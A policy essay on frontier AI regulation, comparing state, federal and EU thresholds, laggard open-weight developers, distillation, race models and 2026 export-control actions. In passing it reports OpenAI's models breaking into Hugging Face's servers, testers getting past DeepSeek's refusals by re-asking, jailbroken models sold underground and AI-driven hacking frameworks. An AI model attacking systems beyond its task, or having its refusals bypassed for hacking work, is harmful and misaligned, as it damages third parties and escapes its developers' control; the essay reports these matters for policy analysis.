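| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
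| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers register and help fund the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
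| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, audits and licensed outside verifiers | Civil penalties, plus court orders | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, then two tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Reports for all; framework and audit in the middle tier; continuing outside assessment in the top tier | $1 million per violation per day | Introduced July 2026, not enacted |
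| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Regular reports on dangerous abilities and major decisions | – | Illustration in a paper |

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). New York then moved its own law much closer to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes two levels of duties in the New York law. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also have a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. New York also gave its regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, broad power to write further rules, which California did not do.

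Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because leading developers operate in all three states. That seems right for what companies have to publish, but the penalties are tiny for the largest labs. At its November run rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at three percent of revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at that rate. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the Commission can now demand access to models for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks.

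Definitions matter as much as thresholds. New York requires a report when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, drops the condition about injury. It would therefore more clearly cover the incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers but, as far as is known, didn't physically hurt anyone.

### Five invented firms

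The differences between the triggers are easier to see when all of them apply to the same companies. The figures here are made up.

- **A consumer lab** trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It has $20 billion in annual revenue, spends $12 billion a year on AI research and has 400 million users, but sells nothing to the federal government.
- **A defense integrator** installs other companies' models for the Pentagon. It has $4 billion in revenue, a $200 million research budget and 50,000 users.
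- **A lab with no revenue** spends $2 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which only its own staff use.
- **A distillation firm** has 40 employees, $30 million in revenue and a $40 million research budget. Its model took 2 × 10^24 operations, has three million users and is nearly as capable as the leaders'.
- **A retailer** has $60 billion in revenue and a $3 billion AI budget. It spends $2.6 billion of this on other companies' models and $400 million on developing its own shopping software, which 50 million people use. It also sells office supplies to federal agencies.

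| Trigger | Consumer lab | Defense integrator | Lab with no revenue | Distillation firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute over 10^26 or 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue over $500 million | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only if buying AI counts |
| More than a million monthly users | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
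| Its own model shows a dangerous capability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holds a federal contract | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *State laws* | Full duties | None | Light duties | None | None |
| *EU rule* | Covered | None | Probably once it offers a model in Europe | Only if the Commission designates its model | None |
| *FRONTIER Act* | Top tier | None | Lowest tier | None | None |

Three of these firms have built a model with dangerous abilities, but a law triggered by federal contracts would cover none of them. It would cover the integrator, which is a sensible target for rules about how agencies use AI, and the retailer, which isn't. Limiting the trigger to suppliers of AI would exclude the retailer but still miss all three developers. The example understates how well a contract trigger would capture real developers, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025.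 But if the consumer lab sold ChatGPT-style access to one agency for a dollar, its entry in the contract row would change to yes, although its model would be exactly as dangerous as before.

Capability is the only single trigger that covers all three developers and nobody else. But someone would have to test the models first, and the lab with no revenue has no customers who might notice what its model can do. Compute and research spending would each cover that lab without any test, but not the distillation firm. Whether such firms are dangerous enough to need rules is a separate question.

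The lab with no revenue shows the biggest flaw in the state laws. The lab's model matters because of what it might do inside the company, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to report on internal use. The lab must report a serious incident after it happens but doesn't have to publish a plan to prevent one. The Great American AI Act's revenue threshold would have left the same gap. The FRONTIER Act would too, because the lab has less than $50 million in sales, even though it spends $6 billion in 36 months.

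The retailer example shows why lawmakers combine triggers. The company spends $1.2 billion on its own development over 36 months, which is above the FRONTIER Act's middle threshold, and its revenue is far above that threshold. Only the compute condition keeps the retailer out of a law about catastrophic risk.

### Combining the triggers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing a stricter safety bill in 2024. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts the possible triggers for regulation by whether they concern the developer, the cost of a model, the model itself or its effects on the world. It advises against relying on general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. It describes compute as the most attractive measure of cost for now, but recommends combining it with other measures. It also describes test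 results and observed effects as promising, though harder to use in practice.

The experts also recommend choosing a trigger that suits each rule's purpose, and keeping the power to replace a measure as well as to change its threshold. SB 53 follows some of this advice, since it starts with compute and adds revenue only for the heavier duties. However, revenue measures company size, so it is much better suited to deciding who can afford an audit than to deciding who should report on the dangers of internal use.

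If a law applies only to companies that meet two conditions, a company can avoid it by failing either one. If meeting either condition is enough, the law covers more firms, including some that pose little danger. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act impose their heavier duties only on companies that meet every condition. The EU's approach is closer to accepting any one condition, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold.

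A reasonable compromise would require basic reports, including on internal use, from any developer that passes either a compute threshold or a research-spending threshold. Officials could then use tests to decide which developers need audits or stronger safeguards. In the example, this rule would cover both large labs but not the integrator or the retailer, as long as the law counted spending on building general-purpose models and not on buying them. It would not cover the distillation firm unless officials could designate it.

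The FRONTIER Act gives officials only part of the flexibility that the California experts recommend. A new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account improvements in training efficiency, but could only raise them. That would help if too many harmless models passed 10^26 operations, but it would not bring in dangerous models trained with fewer.

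### The Great American AI Act and its critics

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have required every large frontier developer to hire a private verifier to assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the verifiers. In exchange, the draft would have preempted, or overridden, many state AI laws for three years.

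In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but would reject it as written. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks its main advantage over state laws is the power to write detailed rules. Under California's law, xAI could comply by publishing a bare-bones safety framework. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard for such documents. It could also have stopped auditors from competing to be the most lenient, a competition Bullock expects in Illinois because each lab there pays its own auditor.

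The preemption clause covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes this as making the three state frontier laws national standards, while overriding a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the new rules, and states could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI.

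Bullock thinks courts would read the clause more broadly. They might consider a state law's practical effect as well as its nominal subject, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. If a chatbot company could obey a state child-safety law only by retraining its model, a judge might decide that the law regulates development. Bullock also expects the clause to override a Texas law against building systems to produce child sexual abuse material. The larger loss would be the laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be greater and Congress may still be slow to act. This is a strong objection, since states have passed three frontier laws and Congress has passed none.

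Another critic, a safety group, complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that most of the new system would expire after three years along with the preemption, and that government licensing of verifiers could lead to regulatory capture. Cato still preferred published rules to the sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

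Bullock found two gaps in the duties. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although a lab could create a serious danger without breaking any law. It also allowed penalties for a developer that failed to hire a verifier, but did not clearly require the developer to act on the verifier's findings.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill is much closer to the trade Bullock wanted, in which federal rules override state rules only on the same subjects. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill would block new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. States could still protect minors and set terms for the AI they buy.

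The new bill narrows the second gap but doesn't close it. Officials would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The summary lists no whistleblower protections. Only developers in the top tier, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. A lab could have a leading model for some time before it reached that tier.

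In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought a September committee vote and wanted to add language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, but records no vote. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

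## The case for covering laggards as well

A small firm that distills a strong model can escape every American frontier law, and in practice so can a Chinese company that publishes its weights. The argument for covering these laggards is that a capability is dangerous no matter who has it, followers reach each new capability within months, and they may take less care with it than the leaders did.

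The damage a model can do hardly depends on who built it. A model that can break into a hospital's network does the same harm whether its developer employs 40 people or 4,000. But by the time a follower catches up, defenders have had a chance to fix some weaknesses. The delay helps more in software, where a patch can take days, than in biology, where a vaccine can take years. Followers are also more likely than frontier labs to publish their models' weights, which is irreversible.

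### How many months behind

To measure a lag, researchers test a follower's model, find the earliest leading model that scored as well, and count the months between the two release dates. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute did this for hacking, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

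The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) covers more subjects and borrows its method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits these numbers to the results so that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) scores models' abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind.

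DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. But a developer can choose which tests it reports, and questions from public tests can end up in its training data. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern for open models generally, with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

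The newest estimate is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Models | Subject | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

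These numbers come from different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap widened after July. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

A model can also be close behind the leaders on general tests but much further behind in dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

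The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models turned an average of 20 of these into attacks that let them run any code, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

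Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, whereas a real company might notice the first few attempts. The result therefore applies mostly to small, poorly defended organizations, of which there are a great many.

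### Catching up by distillation

One way to close the gap is distillation. The follower buys ordinary access to the stronger model and sends it many questions. It records the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. The follower doesn't need the leader's weights or training methods, and it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced the good answers.

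Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train several smaller models. A fairly large distilled model keeps most of R1's ability, but a tiny one does not. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, and the distilled models scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.

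Distillation requires a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI thinks, on weak evidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut a laggard's needs by a factor of five, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a twofold one. That would help a lot, but the laggard would still have to do its own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning skills.

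Distillation also gives leading labs some control over laggards. A leading lab can look for customers who send millions of systematic questions and cut them off, or offer its strongest model only to selected customers. A law that made leading labs look for such customers would slow some laggards that the law didn't cover.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example of both distillation and its limits. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the model's weak hacking results support the accusation. A plausible reason is that Anthropic's safeguards block many questions about attacking computers, so a developer that copies the answers gets few examples of that skill. If so, safeguards at the leading labs reduce the danger from weaker copies as well as from ordinary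 customers.

### Do laggards take less care?

The best-known comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026), for which a panel of independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic received the top grade, a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

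Laggards therefore do worse on average, but there are exceptions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, although it has far more computing power than most laggards. Meta rose to fourth. DeepSeek and Mistral ranked below xAI, so Z.ai and Alibaba must have taken fifth and sixth place. xAI, an American lab with a Pentagon contract, ranked below the developer of the best open-weight hacking model of June 2026.

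The index measures what companies do and disclose, including how they assess risks and govern themselves, but not whether any particular model is safe. A company with a large policy staff can probably produce more of the documents graders look for, and a secretive company may take precautions the graders never see.

Tests of the models give more direct evidence, and the leaders do better on these too. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, and it helped develop cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

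Users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the most important precautions come before publication, when the developer decides what to leave out of the training data, what to test for and whether to release the weights. Laggards can take these precautions, but there is less evidence about how often they do.

### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026, that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use what NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs, originally for security testers, direct an AI model through an attack, record its findings and prompt it to retry when it fails. The attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies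 tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

Attackers' use of cheap open models is mainly a reason to cover laggards, because the leading labs keep their best models closed. Their use of illegal resellers is mainly a reason to cover the leaders. Resellers, perhaps using a false name or a stolen account, supply unauthorized access to an API, the connection through which a customer's software uses a model on the developer's servers. They probably deal mostly in closed models, since there would be little reason to pay a criminal for a model that anyone can download. The NCSC gave no figures for how many attackers use each route. Its finding supports duties for both groups, but different ones, because a closed lab can check who its customers are and look for signs of resale, while a developer of open models can only test them before release.

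A closed lab can also ban an account after an attack. Anthropic analyzed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can ban a criminal who runs DeepSeek's model on a private computer. Underground markets also sell jailbroken and custom models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

But many attackers don't need a recent model from anyone. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many groups, as Johnson reports. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the hackers gave an AI agent a target and very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database. A new law on laggards wouldn't affect models like these, because copies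 are already on thousands of computers.

The NCSC emphasizes the victims' defenses, saying that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the frameworks are noisy on a network and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

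### A race with one careful runner

Laggards could also affect safety by putting pressure on the leaders. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models this pressure among several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

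Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower prefers to overtake if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. So the most careful the leader can be without losing is

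s = Δ / e (but never more than 1)

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a laggard close behind is dangerous even if it never wins, because it makes the leader hurry. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the lead doubles, the risk falls to 20 percent. Adding teams can also raise the risk, and the risk grows when teams know more about everyone's capabilities.

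The paper does not cover laws, but adding one is easy. The table uses the same numbers, and its last column adds a third team 0.1 behind the second.

| Law | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Leader must choose full safety | 20% | 80% |
| Every team must choose full safety | 0% | 0% |

When the law binds only the leader, the second team wins. If there is no team behind it, the second team only needs to cut its safety level to just under 0.8. But if a third team is close, those two race each other and the second team's safety level falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A weak law can increase the risk even with just two teams. If the leader has to choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the follower overtakes it at just under 0.3, and the risk rises from 60 to 70 percent.

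This is the best theoretical argument for covering laggards, but it depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, that the losers have nothing more to do, and that every precaution slows development. In practice, several labs sell competing models at once, and better security can protect a lead as well as delay a release. A follower with a tenth of the computing power also can't overtake the leader just by skipping safety tests.

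The results of a second model are more hopeful. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), Theodor Cimpeanu and four colleagues simulated developers racing against their neighbors in a network. Each developer chooses either a safe approach or an unsafe one, which is faster and cheaper but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Over time, developers tend to copy more successful neighbors.

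The result depends on how developers are connected. If a few have many connections and most have few, safe behavior spreads more easily than when everyone has a similar number, and regulation is less necessary. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that interventions on a minority of well-connected participants can influence the whole population. That would support regulating only the leaders, as long as other firms copy them.

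The main difference between the two models is that followers calculate how to win in the first and copy whoever is doing well in the second. There is some evidence for each. A dozen developers have now published safety policies of the kind that a few leading labs introduced, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals might not do the same. If a law makes the leaders look less successful, followers also have less reason to copy them.

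### Mortgages and shadow banks

American mortgage lending offers evidence on whether strict rules for some firms push business to others. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules for traditional banks. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, examines what happened to lending by *shadow banks*, which make loans but don't take deposits and so avoid many of those rules.

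Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. To find out why, Buchak and colleagues compared local markets that were affected to different degrees by new requirements, such as higher capital. Traditional banks cut back most where the rules affected them most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using an economic model, Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60 percent of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology, such as online applications.

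An AI law that bound only the leaders could drive some kinds of business to developers it doesn't cover. A customer who wants a model with fewer restrictions can switch to an open-weight one in an afternoon, much as a home buyer can go to another lender. Some customers also switch to save money. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with the DeepSeek model that AISI tested and $85 with Claude, and the DeepSeek model is also cheap for legitimate work.

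Training the most capable models is harder to shift to other firms. A shadow bank could replace a bank that had cut back by hiring loan officers and borrowing money, but a start-up can't quickly replace a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing. Rules that target training and internal use should therefore push less activity to laggards than rules that restrict what a finished model will do for customers.

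In the mortgage case, shadow banks sold most of their loans soon after making them, largely to buyers or investors who relied on government-backed guarantees. The government could therefore set standards for the loans even where it didn't supervise the lender as a bank. It could set standards for open-weight models in a somewhat similar way, through the cloud companies that host them, although a skilled user can run a downloaded model without those companies.

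### Using the time

Supporters of rules for the leaders alone can reply that a lag of several months is useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match those two between August and November. AISI cautions that the earlier lag isn't enough to predict whether followers will repeat such a large jump, and Kimi K3's results in July suggest that some of them need longer.

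Even if followers take the full seven months, that is a short time for a hospital with old computers and a small technical staff. Security fixes can also help attackers. When software's code is public, a fix is often visible before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to work out the original flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that worked after a single click, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag helps only if companies also get updates to users quickly.

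A second reply, from Ball, is that watching the leading labs shows governments which capabilities will soon spread. A regulator could then alert banks months before an open model can break into their systems. But the warning is less precise for any one follower, because a distilled model can acquire its teacher's mathematical ability without its hacking skills, and a specialist developer might build a model that has the hacking skills without the mathematical ability.

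Smaller firms could also have lighter duties instead of none. A developer might have to let a government institute run standard tests for dangerous abilities before it publishes a model's weights, but not have to undergo a yearly audit or write a long safety framework. AISI estimates that one full run of its simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46 at list prices. Paying experts to design such tests costs far more, but an institute can use the same tests for many developers.

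Deciding what happens when a model fails is hard. If the government blocks publication, people lose the benefits of an open-weight model, which can run on private computers without sending data to anyone and which researchers can study closely. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Blocking a model also achieves little if an equally capable one is already available to download. A sensible rule would focus on models that are clearly better at something dangerous than any open model so far, and these will come from a few developers at a time.

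### Developers beyond the law's reach

Most of the evidence about dangerous laggards concerns DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Neither a federal contract condition nor a domestic size threshold covers a foreign developer that publishes its weights. Such a developer may count as small under American laws, because free downloads of its models don't add to its revenue.

Its training compute may be low too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 6 percent of the state laws' threshold. The model was released in January 2026 and scored almost as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5 from five months earlier. Lawmakers could lower the threshold to include it, but enforcing the law abroad would still be hard, and copies of the model would remain in use. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing program doesn't cover open models so far either.

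A duty for laggards would therefore fall mainly on American ones. Some of them are large companies that the state laws already cover, and two well-known American open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4, come from OpenAI and Google, which are leaders. The duty would mostly add start-ups that publish or sell their own models. Testing those models before publication is probably worth the modest cost, since a start-up could one day release something more dangerous than the Chinese models. But testing them would do little about the open models used in the attacks that CrowdStrike described, and a heavier burden could encourage American customers to build on Chinese models instead.

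## Federal powers that do not depend on a contract

In June 2026, without using a contract, the federal government got two leading labs to hold back their newest models. The Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own because officials asked it to. The government can therefore influence a lab that earns its money from consumers and businesses. But Congress wrote the export-control law for other purposes, and officials made the decisions in private.

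Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system for AI models. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether participating labs could share their models with other governments.

### A voluntary program with a secret test

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. The order directs officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

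A lab can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The lab can also help choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

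The order relies on the president's general authority over federal agencies. It names no statute that would let officials demand a model, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. A legal analysis on Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that no statute authorized. A lab can therefore refuse to take part without breaking the law. Taking part gives it no right it can enforce in court, so it has little basis for an appeal if officials take too long or treat a rival better.

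The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the program could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join or the review is too short. Federal purchasing could get labs that want government business to join, as Tillipman argues, but not other labs.

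### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department often uses such letters to keep chip equipment from particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but this one applied to every foreign person.

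Export-control law also covers *deemed exports*, in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. The letter therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Anthropic couldn't check all its users' nationalities on short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

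Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated a whole AI model as a controlled item. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it does not seem to justify a ban on Canadians.

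In a second letter on June 26, the department allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It noted that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

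An export order can only restrict who gets a product. It can't directly require a lab to run a safety test or hire an auditor. But a lab that wants the order lifted will promise other things in negotiations, and the public may never see the full terms.

Because the letter covered foreign employees, it also affected Anthropic's internal work, which ordinary contract clauses rarely do. It would have had no legal effect on a model that only American staff used. American customers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign customers. A lab that verified its customers' nationality could keep selling to Americans under the same order, so this power over domestic releases may not last.

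### A request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the day of the second letter. The government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI gave officials their names. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news". On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier article by Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

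No law required OpenAI to agree. Conner argues that the company must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. This is plausible but hard to prove, since OpenAI might have cooperated anyway to help shape the new framework. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the threat fairly clear in July. He told a House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of labs that don't follow the June order, and that companies now know this (S&P Global, 2026).

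### Challenging an export order in court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually ask a court to strike down a federal regulation because it is arbitrary or because the agency didn't invite comments first. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control law, exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under that law from these requirements.

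A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, arguing that officials had exceeded those powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court decided whether the directive was lawful, so the department could issue a similar one at any time.

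A free-speech challenge is also possible, particularly if the government tries to stop a company from publishing a model's weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by most companies, whether or not they sell to the government. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, for example by advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

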